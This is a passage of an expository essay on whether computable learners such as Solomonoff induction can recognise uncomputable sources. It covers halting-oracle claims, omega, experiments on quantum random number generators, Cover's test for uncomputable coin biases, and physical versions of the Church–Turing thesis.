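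After that, the predictor expects further checks to agree with the box, just as a human believer does. It can also use a source it cannot predict. If two devices print the same uncomputable digits, the predictor soon learns to forecast the second device by copying the first, even if the first device's digits look like coin tosses.

Dai's objection, though, was about belief in the box, while the bound is about forecasts. A human believer also thinks that the box is right about programs that nobody will ever check. The mixture may contain a program that derives its forecasts from axioms about halting oracles, perhaps as a human believer does. If that program gains weight, its forecasts have done well, but the weight is not a probability that its axioms are true, since a program with the same forecasts and no such axioms would gain just as much.

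### The thousand digits of omega

The aliens' sheet of paper, with what they say are the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, tests this defence further. The first n digits of omega would be enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. One could run all programs side by side and, whenever one halted, add 2⁻ᴸ to a running total, where L is the program's length. Once the total reached the number formed by the n digits, any program of up to n bits still running would never halt, because halting would push the total above omega.

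The running total can also rule out some false sheets, by rising past every number that begins with their digits. But if a sheet's number is too large, the total never reaches it, and no finite run can prove that it never will.

Suppose scientists have verified 30 digits of omega, using proofs where necessary. Any program that prints the first n digits of omega must be at least n − c bits long, where c is a fixed constant, so M predicts these digits little better than coin tosses would. People who have seen 30 correct digits would expect the next one to be correct too, so they seem to have learned something that M cannot.

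However, M is at a disadvantage only if its record does not include the sheet. If the record begins with the sheet's digits, M loses about 1,000 bits on them, as any computable forecaster would on digits like these. A short program can then predict each verified digit by copying it from the sheet. If that program is 20 bits longer than one that treats each digit as a coin toss, the two have equal weight after 20 matches, and the copying program has about 1,000 times as much after 30.

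The 30 matches are weaker evidence that the aliens have an oracle. An ordinary computer could have worked out 30 digits and filled the rest of the sheet with coin tosses. The mixture can represent this possibility with a program that stores the number 30 and stops copying after that many digits, which takes only a few more bits.

The 900th digit may never be verified, and neither M nor the believer makes a forecast about it that could be scored. The believer may still hold a true belief about it.

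### A million answers for forty bits

Suppose a judge knows all the right answers and gives some positive weight to the hypothesis that a record of correct answers came from an actual oracle rather than a program. The oracle hypothesis predicts every right answer with certainty, but so does any program that reproduces the record. If the shortest such program is L bits long, the record can improve the oracle's odds against the programs by a factor of at most about 2ᴸ, or L bits.

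A stored table of answers about the first million programs needs a million bits, which would make the evidence for the oracle overwhelming. A much shorter program gives the same answers:

1. Store N, the number of programs, and h, the number of them that halt.
2. Run all N programs side by side until h of them have halted.
3. Answer "halts" for those h programs and "never halts" for the rest.

For a million programs, N and h take about 20 bits each, so the whole program needs about 40 bits, plus a fixed number for the instructions and for separating the two numbers. If we ignore those fixed bits, a million correct answers improve the oracle's odds by a factor of at most about a trillion. For a billion programs, N and h take about 60 bits together, so a thousand times as many answers add only about 20 bits of evidence.

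The same reasoning applies to any listable set, meaning a set whose members some program can print one by one in some order, such as the set of programs that halt. If the learner already knows N, the rival has to store only h. If not, *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* (Kummer, 1996) shows that for some listable sets, no program can avoid the doubled length of about 2 log N, up to a constant, for infinitely many values of N.

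The counting program is no more believable than the stored table as an account of how the aliens built the box, since somebody would have had to find out h. The universal prior doesn't reflect this difficulty because it depends only on the program's length. A buyer who thinks the prior gives the counting program too much weight is relying on further knowledge of how devices get made.

The buyer can get much more evidence per question by asking for the binary digits of omega. The first question is whether the running total ever passes one half, which is equivalent to asking whether a certain program halts. The answer gives the first digit. Each later question tests the midpoint of the remaining range and gives another digit. A thousand questions take six weeks and yield a thousand digits, which no program much shorter than 1,000 bits can reproduce. By contrast, the answers about the first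 million programs contain about as much information as the first 20 digits of omega, if the list runs through all programs in order of length.

A buyer cannot confirm a "no" by waiting, so only a judge who already knows the right answers can count all of this evidence. Coin tosses would be as hard to compress as omega, so the length of the shortest program alone does not distinguish an oracle from a random source.

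### Learners with limited time

The counting program runs until the slowest of the h programs halts, and no computable function of N bounds how long that takes. A learner limited to programs that finish within a time limit would have to exclude the counting program.

J. Barzdins proved in 1968 that a time limit can greatly lengthen the shortest program that prints a sequence. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) state the result in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*. For any listable set, consider the sequence whose bit n is 1 if n belongs to the set and 0 if not. Given n and no time limit, a program of at most log n bits plus a constant can print the first n bits. But for some listable sets, the program must be at least a fixed fraction of n bits long under any computable time limit. This holds even if the limit is 2ⁿ steps or a tower of exponents.

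If that fraction were one hundredth, a time-limited program would need 10,000 bits to describe a million bits of such a stream, while an unlimited one would need about 20 plus a constant. A learner that considered only time-limited alternatives could therefore find very strong evidence against all of them, while one that also considered unlimited programs would find very little. The theorem does not give the size of the fraction, which depends on the time limit and may be tiny.

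The learner would still have evidence only against programs that are fast enough. Daylight and colleagues also prove that, for every computable time limit, there are computable streams whose first n bits take at least n/4 − log n bits to describe under that limit. For a million bits, the bound is about 249,980 bits, although without the limit a program of fixed length prints the whole stream. This makes Finney's worry about a superior alien computer precise, since a slow program's output can look as incompressible to a time-limited learner as an uncomputable source's.

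Their proof builds such streams by diagonalisation. The simplest version produces a single string of n bits. A program runs every program shorter than about n bits for the allowed time and collects the outputs. There are too few short programs to produce every n-bit string, so the program can print one that is missing. This takes longer than the time limit, but it is an ordinary program.

A slow computable stream is hard to compress only until the time limit is long enough for its program to run. Barzdins's stream stays hard to compress under every computable time limit, although its compressed length may be a smaller fraction of the original under longer limits. A learner could therefore keep raising its limit and check whether the compressed length drops sharply. A sharp drop would reveal a program that fits the record. Without one, the stream might still be computable by a program too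 slow for the limits tried so far.

The table compares these sources by the length of the shortest program that prints the first n bits when it is given n.

| Source | Without a time limit | Under a computable time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A computable stream | At most a constant | About n/4 or more for some slow streams |
| Barzdins's listable set | At most log n plus a constant | At least a fixed fraction of n |
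| The digits of omega | About n | About n |
| A fair coin | About n, with very high probability | About n, with very high probability |

*A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the converse of the first row as a theorem. If the description length without a time limit stays below a single constant for every n, the stream is computable. No finite record can show that such a bound holds for every n.

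### Priors that include oracle machines

A prior based on machines with a halting oracle would give the aliens' claim positive weight, so evidence for it could accumulate. Suppose the oracle hypothesis takes 60 bits to state on the chosen machine and the counting program's instructions take 40. After about a thousand correct answers, N and h add 10 bits each to the counting program, and the two hypotheses are equally probable. After a million, N and h take 20 bits each, and the oracle hypothesis is favored by 20 bits, or about a million to one.

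The result depends heavily on the choice of machine. If the oracle hypothesis took 200 bits instead, it would need about 10²⁴ answers to catch up. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objects that there are infinitely many universal machines and no known reason to prefer one. Sterkenburg makes the related point that the probabilities two ordinary universal priors assign to a given record can differ by any factor, depending on the choice of machines.

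Adding an oracle does not always add uncomputable hypotheses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that an oracle containing only finitely many bits of information can be built into a different ordinary machine, which gives an ordinary universal prior. A prior with a halting oracle assumes more, because it builds in an infinite, uncomputable set of facts.

Enlarging the class also sets a new upper limit. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that, for any ordinary oracle, even machines with that oracle cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the enlarged class. The same problem arises with stronger oracles, much as Dai's objection would suggest.

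Reflective oracles avoid part of this problem. They answer questions about the probable outputs of machines that use the same oracle, and may answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either definite answer would be wrong, but the oracle can answer "yes" half the time, which makes the two digits equally likely. With a fixed reflective oracle, a machine can compute the forecasts of every hypothesis in the class. Some sources are still outside the class, including a device that solves the halting problem for machines with that oracle.

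A computable learner has no halting oracle to consult. Suppose it assigns 1% of its prior to the claim that the box is a halting oracle and the rest to computable hypotheses. To update on an answer from the box, it would have to know what a true halting oracle would have said. Kelly and Schulte's argument about Bayesian methods implies that any learner that could compute its probabilities under such a prior could also compute the halting bits.

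The weaker claim that the box is an arbitration oracle might seem safer, since a program can refute it with certainty if it is false, and it allows many different sets of answers. M gives it probability zero too:

1. Suppose that a universal machine fed with coin tosses had a positive chance of printing a complete set of correct arbitration answers. By a standard theorem of probability, there would be some finite series of tosses after which the chance exceeded two thirds.
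2. To answer a question about a program P, try all continuations of that series side by side. Stop when continuations with a total probability of more than one third agree on an answer. This must happen, because the successful continuations have a total probability above two thirds and give only two possible answers.
3. If P stops, only unsuccessful continuations can be wrong about it, and their total probability is below one third. The chosen answer is therefore correct. If P never stops, either answer is acceptable.
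4. This procedure would be a computable arbitration oracle, which cannot exist.

Every computable prior also gives the claim probability zero, because M gives every record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any computable prior gives it. A computable Bayesian learner can therefore never give the claim any credence, although a simpler learner can accept it until an error appears.

Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* argues that a rule of rational belief is not a norm for real agents if no computable agent could satisfy it. On that view, a computable learner is not irrational for giving these claims probability zero, but it may need a method other than Bayesian updating to take them seriously.

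### What computable Bayesian learners can learn

The defence of the universal prior relied on a predictor that no learner can run. Hilary Putnam had already identified this problem in 1963, when he criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam required that such a method be computable and that it eventually detect every computable pattern. No method can meet both requirements, because every computable predictor fails on some computable stream. On such a stream, a forecaster that gives probabilities can lose at least one bit at every step, while a forecaster designed for the stream would lose nothing.

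Solomonoff's predictor satisfies the first of Putnam's requirements by giving up the second. Sterkenburg objects to the proposal that a learner could run an approximation of the predictor and stop at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable forecaster, to which Putnam's argument applies. If no program could make that decision, a computable learner can't follow the method.

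Belot examines what computable Bayesian learners can achieve when they know that their stream is computable. A learner predicts a stream confidently if the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1. A computable Bayesian learner can confidently predict every stream in a class only if a single program can generate them all, possibly along with other computable streams. No program can generate all the computable streams and nothing else, so no computable Bayesian learner can confidently predict every computable stream.

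Some classes that are easy to learn fail this condition. Belot's example is the class of self-describing streams. Each begins with some number k of 0s followed by a 1, and program number k generates the whole stream. A simple method predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, counts the 0s, and then runs program k to predict the rest. It makes at most one mistake on any self-describing stream. Yet no computable Bayesian learner can predict all of these streams confidently.

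In what Belot calls diffident learning, the learner needs only to give the correct next bit a probability above one half from some point on. By this standard, a computable Bayesian can match any computable method. It starts each forecast at one half and runs the other method. If that method predicts 0 after five steps, the Bayesian raises its probability for 0 to 0.500001. A slower prediction moves the probability even less, and if no prediction ever comes, the forecast stays at one half. Any computable Bayesian that learns all the self-describing streams must also make forecasts very close to one half. For any margin around one half, however small, it must make infinitely many forecasts within that margin on at least one of those streams.

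Belot also proves that such a learner cannot give probability one to the set of computable streams, even if it knows that its stream is in that set. It has to choose between a prior that reflects this knowledge and a prior that can learn more streams but gives some probability to uncomputable ones before seeing any data. A computable learner's credence that its source is uncomputable may therefore come from how it learns computable streams, without any evidence that the source is unusual.

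## Experiments on random physical sources

Commercial quantum random number generators turn the results of quantum measurements into bits, and their output may be uncomputable. Several groups have searched long records of these bits for signs that no program produced them.

### Why a fair coin is not outside the hypothesis class

An ideal quantum generator behaves like a fair coin, which produces an uncomputable sequence with probability one. *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that shows how small a share of all sequences are computable. The test numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and rejects a stream if, for some program e, the stream's first e + 11 bits match that program's output.

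- Every computable stream fails this test, because it matches its own program forever.
- A fair coin matches program e for e + 11 tosses with probability at most 2⁻⁽ᵉ⁺¹¹⁾. Over all programs these probabilities add up to at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the coin fails with probability below one in a thousand.

Requiring longer matches makes the coin's chance of failing as small as one likes.

A computable learner can carry out this test by running all programs in parallel. If it answers "uncomputable" until it finds a match, it settles on the right answer for every computable stream and, with probability above 99.9%, for a fair coin. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because the learner is still wrong about uncomputable streams that happen to match a program's output for long enough at the start.

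The test is infeasible in practice because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. A typical 100-bit program has a number near 2¹⁰⁰, so detecting it would take more than 10³⁰ bits of data. Abbott and colleagues add that the result depends on how the programs are numbered, and no single numbering is the natural choice.

A fair coin's probabilities are computable, so Solomonoff's mixture includes the forecaster that gives each toss probability one half, and no other forecaster does better on average. A perfect forecast exists for a device that prints the digits of Chaitin's omega, but no computable learner can produce it.

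### Quantum bits compared with software

Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, compared ten strings of 2³² bits (about 4.3 billion) from each of five sources. Two were quantum devices, the commercial Quantis generator and one built in Vienna. Both send photons at a half-transparent mirror and record which way each photon goes. The other three were computable: the random number functions in the programs Mathematica and Maple, and the binary digits of π.

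| Test | What it measures | Quantum and computable sources that it told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Borel normality | How evenly short blocks of bits occur | Both devices from all three computable sources |
| Random walk | How far a walker strays who steps up for 1 and down for 0 | Quantis from all three, Vienna from Mathematica and π |
| Book stack | How often recent bytes recur | Quantis from Mathematica and π |
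| Shannon entropy | How varied the bits are within a sliding window | None |
| Solovay–Strassen | How well the bits serve in a test for prime numbers | None |

The two quantum devices, Quantis and Vienna, differed from the computable sources because they were worse imitations of a fair coin, though Calude and colleagues took the differences as evidence of incomputability. On the normality test, the measure of unevenness averaged about 207,000 for Quantis and 337,000 for Vienna, against 40,000 to 60,000 for the computable sources. In the random walk test, a fair coin would cover an average range of roughly 105,000 steps. The computable sources averaged between 82,000 and 125,000, Vienna 153,000 and Quantis 211,000. The two devices also differed from each other on the normality test, which a shared uncomputability could not explain.

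### A primality test as a probe

Abbott and colleagues wanted tests that would respond to uncomputability itself. They built four of them on the Solovay–Strassen method, which uses random numbers to find out whether a number n is prime:

1. Pick a random number between 1 and n − 1 and do a quick calculation with it.
2. If n is prime, the calculation never gives the verdict "composite". If n is composite, at least half of the possible picks expose it.
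3. Repeat with new picks. After k picks that expose nothing, a composite n has escaped with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that the method makes no mistakes if the picks are derived in a certain way from a long enough incompressible string. A program's long outputs are compressible, so software might in principle do worse than a quantum source.

The quantum source was a superconducting circuit with three energy levels. Abbott and colleagues compared it with π and four software generators, using 80 strings of 2²⁶ bits (about 67 million) from each. Three of the tests used the 246,683 Carmichael numbers with up to 16 digits, which are composite numbers that pass the Fermat primality test.

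The first test counted the picks needed to expose every Carmichael number as composite, and it showed no difference between the sources. The second counted the bits used, and the quantum source did better than several of the others. Abbott and colleagues then swapped every 0 and 1 in the strings, which cannot affect whether a sequence is computable, and the quantum source did worse. They concluded that a slight bias in the device probably caused the difference. The third test formed its picks as the Chaitin–Schwartz theorem requires, and it also showed no difference between the sources.

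The fourth test counted failures, in which a whole series of picks did not show that a composite number was composite. Failures are so rare that the test could use only odd composites below 50. The quantum source differed from three software generators on the original strings but from none on the swapped ones. Abbott and colleagues reported no conclusive evidence of incomputability.

Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, repeated the tests with strings 25 times as long and 8.2 million Carmichael numbers. They used two other quantum sources, one based on vacuum fluctuations and one on entangled photons, and found no difference that pointed to incomputability.

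The entangled-photon source was slow, so the experimenters cut its output into pieces of 64,000 bits and repeated each piece more than 26,000 times. The first and third tests did not detect the repetition. Tests that miss such an obvious pattern are unlikely to detect that bits came from a well-designed program, so a null result from them gives little evidence about whether quantum bits are computable.

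### A claimed detection

In *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023) reported the first experimental demonstration of incomputability. They ran the fourth test on ten strings of 2³² bits from an improved superconducting quantum generator, Python's generator and SHA-3, a cryptographic function. The quantum strings differed from those of each other source with a p-value of 0.0047, just under the paper's threshold of 0.005.

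Kavulich and colleagues published failure rates that are useful for comparison. These rates are averages over the vacuum source and four software generators, which did not differ significantly.

| Source | Average failures for the number 9 | Average failures for the number 15 |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 265.6 | 60.3 |
| Python | 260.1 | 58 |
| Superconducting generator | 536.4 | 131.9 |
| Expected at the rates of Kavulich and colleagues | About 258 | About 60 |

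Another quantum source thus behaved like software, and only the superconducting generator stood out. It also had twice as many failures as the rest, although an incompressible string should have none. Agüero Trejo and colleagues argue that better randomness produces more varied picks, which makes the rare failures easier to find.

Bias in the source is a simpler explanation. For the number 9, the only picks that fail to show that it is composite are 1 and 8, which come from the three-bit blocks 000 and 111. The test fails only when about a dozen such blocks occur in a row, and a source that favours one bit produces them more often. The device misread its highest energy level about 22% of the time, so some bias would be unsurprising. The paper does not report repeating the test with 0s and 1s swapped.

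Later work has not produced a clearer detection. *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs* (2025) compares streams from quantum and software sources to support a theorem about the limits of quantum generators. In *Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and Stoica (2026) propose testing the device instead of its output. A photon passes through the generator's optical circuit and then through a second circuit that reverses each step, so it should return to its original state. This checks that the device works as the theory requires, although it can miss errors that both circuits share. The claim that the output is uncomputable then rests on the theory.

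### Why output alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose a statistical test accepts 99% of all million-bit strings. A program can run the test on each string in order and print the first one that passes, and its output is computable. The same method works for any finite collection of tests, as long as at least one string passes them all.

The designers of a practical generator don't need to know the tests in advance. Cryptographic generators stretch a secret seed of perhaps 256 bits into a much longer string. Trying every seed could expose the generator, because 2²⁵⁶ seeds can produce only a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, but nobody can try that many. If the generator is as good as cryptographers hope, every test that people can feasibly run gives the same results for it as for a fair coin.

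Abbott and colleagues give the simpler example of a box that prints the binary digits of π, starting from the ten-billionth. Observers who did not know this would think the output was random, because the digits of π pass all the standard tests for randomness.

No string can rule out a fair coin either, because a fair coin gives every million-bit string the same probability. *Experiment indicates that Realism, not Locality, is false in Quantum Mechanics* (2025) therefore concludes that one can show that a series is not random but never that it is. Measuring how far a string can be compressed does not help, because that criterion applies to infinitely long sequences and does not suit practical lengths, as *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) points out.

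### From Kochen–Specker to uncomputability

Quantum theory usually predicts only the probability of a measurement result, which leaves open whether something the theory omits fixes the result in advance. The Kochen–Specker theorem limits that possibility for systems with at least three distinguishable states. On a three-state system, physicists can make yes-or-no measurements in groups of three, and exactly one measurement in each group gives "yes". The same measurement can belong to several groups, and the theorem shows that it is impossible to assign one fixed result to each measurement so that every group has exactly one "yes".

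A stronger version identifies particular questions that have no fixed answer. Agüero Trejo and colleagues list its three assumptions:

- **Admissibility:** any fixed answers agree with quantum theory, so each group has exactly one "yes".
- **Non-contextuality:** a fixed answer does not depend on which group the experimenter measures.
- **The eigenstate principle:** if a physicist prepares the system in some state, the question of whether it is in that state has a fixed answer.

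Given these, any question to which quantum theory assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 has no fixed answer. To connect this to computability, Agüero Trejo and colleagues add what they call the epr principle, after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. It holds that if repeating a measurement endlessly gives a computable sequence, the answers were fixed in advance.

Endlessly repeating a measurement with no fixed answer therefore always produces an uncomputable sequence. No program could correctly output infinitely many of the digits, even if it were allowed to skip the rest. Calude and colleagues note that the device could still print a billion 0s in a row, as long as it did not print 0s forever.

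The argument depends mostly on the epr principle. Someone who thinks pure chance could produce a computable sequence, though with probability zero, has no reason to accept the principle. Without it, quantum theory's probabilities still make the sequence uncomputable with probability one, which *Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* (2012) counts as a weaker claim than provable incomputability. No finite record could show the difference, and Abbott and colleagues accept that the stronger guarantee alone brings no observable advantage. Non-contextuality is also open to doubt, since Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory that makes the same predictions as quantum theory, is contextual.

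### From Bell correlations to uncomputability

Bell's theorem concerns two experimenters who are far apart and measure entangled particles. Each chooses a setting and records a result. No model can reproduce the correlations between their results if each result depends only on the local setting and on instructions the particles carried with them. A deterministic model must therefore let some results depend on the distant setting, although experimenters cannot use the correlations to send messages.

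*Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (2016) proves that this hidden influence would become usable if a program generated the results. In outline:

1. The experimenters run many rounds, then meet and compare their settings and results.
2. They search a list of programs for the first one that reproduces the whole record. After enough rounds, their choice predicts all later rounds correctly.
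3. The program tells them in which future rounds one person's result will depend on the other's setting. In those rounds, the sender chooses a setting and the receiver reads it from the result, sooner than light could have carried the message.

The search requires an upper bound on the running time of the model's program, because otherwise the experimenters could wait forever for a candidate program's output. The experimenters must also choose their settings independently of the model. Under those conditions, a deterministic model that reproduces the correlations and forbids signalling must be uncomputable.

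*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) reaches a related conclusion without assuming determinism. It begins with an idealised pair of devices whose results differ exactly when both settings are 1. If a program could print all of the first device's results, the second experimenter could choose setting 1 and compare the program's output with the second device's result to learn the first experimenter's setting. That would be a signal, so if signalling is impossible, the first device's results must be uncomputable. The paper extends the argument to correlations that laboratories can produce.

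The argument requires the experimenters' settings to be incompressible, so it shows only that uncomputable settings lead to uncomputable results. It does not rule out a world in which both the settings and the results are computable.

A learner can accept both Bell arguments and still use computable models that include chance. Ordinary quantum theory treats the results as random, gives their probabilities and rules out signalling. Only a learner that insists on determinism has to choose between signalling and an uncomputable model.

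### A coin with an uncomputable bias

The learner's models could fall short if the probabilities themselves were uncomputable, as with a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number. The learner can still predict such a coin well using Laplace's rule, which sets the probability of heads to (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). Over a million tosses, the rule's expected total log loss is only about ten bits more than that of a forecaster who knows the true bias. It is harder to determine whether the bias is computable.

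Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, showed how to test whether the bias belongs to a given countable set, such as the fractions. The test needs the set as a numbered list:

1. Make the jth decision after j⁶ tosses, and keep it until the next one.
2. Calculate the share of heads and put a margin around it. For n tosses, the margin is slightly more than √(2v log log n / n), where v is the variance of the tosses, about one quarter for a nearly fair coin.
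3. Find the first number on the list that lies within the margin.
4. If it is among the first j numbers on the list, answer that it is the bias. Otherwise, answer that the bias is not on the list.

The test needs the fourth step because every margin contains fractions, whatever the true bias. The test accepts a number only if it comes early enough on the list. Since 1/7 is 18th on Cover's list of fractions, the test cannot accept it until the 18th decision, after about 34 million tosses.

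With probability one, the test makes only finitely many mistakes if the bias is on the list, and the same is true for almost every bias that is not. After a million tosses, the margin is about 0.0012 on each side and only ten numbers are eligible, so at most about 2.3% of possible biases are close enough to an eligible number to cause a false match. After a trillion tosses, a hundred numbers are eligible, but the share is below 0.03%. The sum of these shares over all decisions is finite, so by a standard theorem almost every bias comes that close to an eligible number only finitely often.

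The exceptions are unlisted numbers that early entries on the list repeatedly approximate unusually well. The set of exceptions has total length zero, so a randomly chosen bias has probability zero of being one. The theorem does not provide a way to tell whether a particular bias is an exception, and the learner can never tell whether it has made its last mistake.

Cover also reports a Bayesian version, suggested by David Blackwell, that puts some prior weight on the fractions and some on the irrational numbers. With probability one, the weight on the correct group approaches 1, again with a negligible set of exceptions. A Bayesian learner can therefore become confident that a bias is not on a list, even if the learner could never write down the bias itself.

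Other researchers have extended the test. *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (1975) gives a version for coins that needs only eight memory states, and Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) cover some uncountable sets. Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, showed that a computable test can recognise exactly those sets of fractions for which a program can decide membership in the limit.

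For example, suppose a coin has bias 1/(n + 2) for some whole number n, and the learner must decide whether program n halts. The learner uses Cover's test to find n, runs program n, and answers "never halts" until the program halts. With probability one, the learner eventually settles on the right answer. If the question is instead whether program n halts on every input, no computable test can succeed for every n.

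### Why the test cannot cover all computable numbers

The computable numbers are countable, so Cover's theorem applies to them. A learner with a list of all of them could eventually determine, with probability one, whether almost any coin had a computable bias. But no program can produce that list, for the same reason that no program can list all the computable sequences.

Listing all programs instead does not help, because the learner cannot always tell whether a program that has stopped printing digits will resume. Cover acknowledged that the third step requires a position on the list that nobody can compute.

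Cover recommended a smaller list, consisting of the numbers that one can generate from whole numbers by primitive recursion, a restricted form of programming in which every calculation finishes. The list includes all the fractions, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, and nearly every number that mathematicians use. A program can produce this list, so a computable learner can run the test.

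The answer "not on the list" then shows only that the bias lies outside a large class of computable numbers, not that it is uncomputable. If the coin's bias were omega, the test would settle on that answer with probability one, because omega's digits are too random for it to be one of the exceptions. But the test would give the same answer for almost any bias missing from the list, and some computable numbers are missing because calculating them requires more than primitive recursion.

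Cover applied the same reasoning to constants of nature. In 1951 the physicist Lenz noticed that the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's was very close to 6π⁵, about 1836.118. Cover cited a measured value of 1836.109, with an uncertainty of 0.011. He proposed accepting such a formula only if its position on a list of plausible formulas, multiplied by the measurement's margin of error, was much less than 1. A close match to a formula far down the list is likely to be a coincidence. Later measurements put the ratio at about 1836.153, which rules out 6π⁵.

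## What physical theory says about uncomputable behaviour

The statistical tests on quantum generators have found no clear sign that their output is uncomputable. A learner could look instead to physical theory, which covers cases nobody has observed. Some arguments from physics imply that every process is computable, while others describe processes that no program could reproduce.

### Calculating by rule and physical processes

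The Church–Turing thesis concerns only what a person can calculate by following rules, and Turing's argument for it relied on human limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person can take in only so many symbols at a glance and can be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. Waves and atoms need not have these limits, so the argument does not apply to physics.

Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, separate three physical versions of the thesis.

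| Version | Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | No physical computer can compute more than a Turing machine | A working hypercomputer |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy | A process that no program can approximate, even if nobody could compute with it |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can work out every aspect of any physical system's behaviour | A question about a system's behaviour that no program can answer, such as whether it will ever settle down |

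If a Turing machine with an endless tape counted as a physical system, it would violate the super-bold version, because no program can work out in general whether it will halt. It would not violate the bold version, since another Turing machine could simulate it step by step.

Copeland and colleagues regard all three versions as unproven and know of no empirical evidence against the bold one. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) also says that nobody knows which forms of the thesis, if any, are correct. It adds that recent discussion has turned to whether anyone could ever confirm that a system had greater powers.

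A physical version can also be true of one theory and false of another. *Hypercomputation* cites a thesis by the logician Georg Kreisel about what current theory allows discrete systems to do. That thesis could be true even if nature did something uncomputable.

*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) objects to this division, arguing that the traditional thesis is about algorithms, so an analogue device that follows no algorithm would not refute it. The dispute is mainly about what to call the thesis, since the aliens' box would be just as uncomputable if it followed no algorithm.

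### Zuse's universe and Penrose's brain

The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed in 1969 that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell turns on or off depending on its eight neighbours. If Zuse was right, a program could in principle reproduce everything that happens.

Copeland and colleagues doubt Zuse's claim that the universe is a computer, though they think the universe may still be computable. Zuse's supporters would have to show how known physics emerges from an underlying computation and find experimental evidence of that computation. They would also have to explain what hardware carries it out. Electrons and silicon can't be that hardware, because on Zuse's view they are products of the computation.

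The mathematician Roger Penrose holds that the action of the human brain is uncomputable. He argues from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose thinks mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and he concludes that no program they could know to be sound can capture their understanding.

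Copeland and colleagues object that this argument works equally well against machines with a halting oracle, and against machines with ever stronger oracles, so it would rule out any definite physical account of the mind. They treat Penrose's conclusion as an empirical hypothesis with no supporting evidence so far.

### Gandy's conditions on mechanisms

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, argued that no discrete, deterministic machine can compute more than a Turing machine. He assumed that a machine's smallest parts have some minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. From these assumptions he drew four principles, which are roughly as follows:

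- A set of states and a rule for getting from each state to the next describe the machine completely.
- For each machine, there is a limit to how complicated the structure of a state can be.
- Every state consists of basic parts of a limited number of types.
- What happens to a part in one step depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size.

The Game of Life satisfies all four principles. Its grid can be as large as one likes and any number of cells can change at once, but a short table covers everything that can happen to a single cell. A program can apply the table to one cell after another. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can simulate every machine that satisfies the principles.

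The proof does not cover everything physics might allow. Gandy excluded analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously, and Newtonian machines that use arbitrarily fast messengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the laws of nature could themselves contain something uncomputable. Suppose every cell in a grid flipped at step n if program n halts, and stayed the same otherwise. Each cell would still depend only on its neighbourhood and the time, but no program could predict the grid.

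Copeland and colleagues also found a hidden assumption that each stage of a machine's operation follows from the stage immediately before it. In some designs based on general relativity, the machine's answer depends on whether a signal ever arrives during an endless computation. If no signal arrives, the answer is fully determined, but not by a last step, because an endless computation doesn't have one.

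### Deutsch's principle and continuous quantities

In 1985 Deutsch proposed the broader principle that a universal computer working by finite means could perfectly simulate any physical system that one could, in principle, build. He pointed out that a Turing machine does not meet this standard for classical physics, where positions and speeds vary continuously, because a machine with discrete states cannot match a continuum exactly. The bold version of the thesis avoids this problem by requiring only simulation to any desired accuracy.

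Deutsch's own candidate was a universal quantum computer. He showed that it could not compute any function that a Turing machine cannot. He believed, but did not prove, that it could also simulate every physical system, which would mean that no physical system could be a halting oracle. Nielsen pointed out in *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* (1997) that a quantum computer works with a finite number of independent states, while some natural processes may involve infinitely many. Nobody had shown that a quantum computer could simulate all such processes.

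*Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (Case, 2011) starts from the point, also made by Deutsch, that experimenters record only finitely many readings of finite precision. Case's working hypotheses are that reality is discrete and that a program could calculate its expected behaviour, meaning the probabilities of what happens. However, the records would also be finite in a continuous world, so they cannot be used to tell whether reality is discrete or continuous.

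### The information in a bounded region

Another argument for computability starts from the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of space can hold. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, express it in terms of a computer's size D, its energy E and the number N of its possible memory states. For a black hole, which should reach the limit, they give

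ln N ≤ πDE

in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are 1. By this formula, a box one metre across with a mass of one kilogram could hold at most about 10⁴³ bits.

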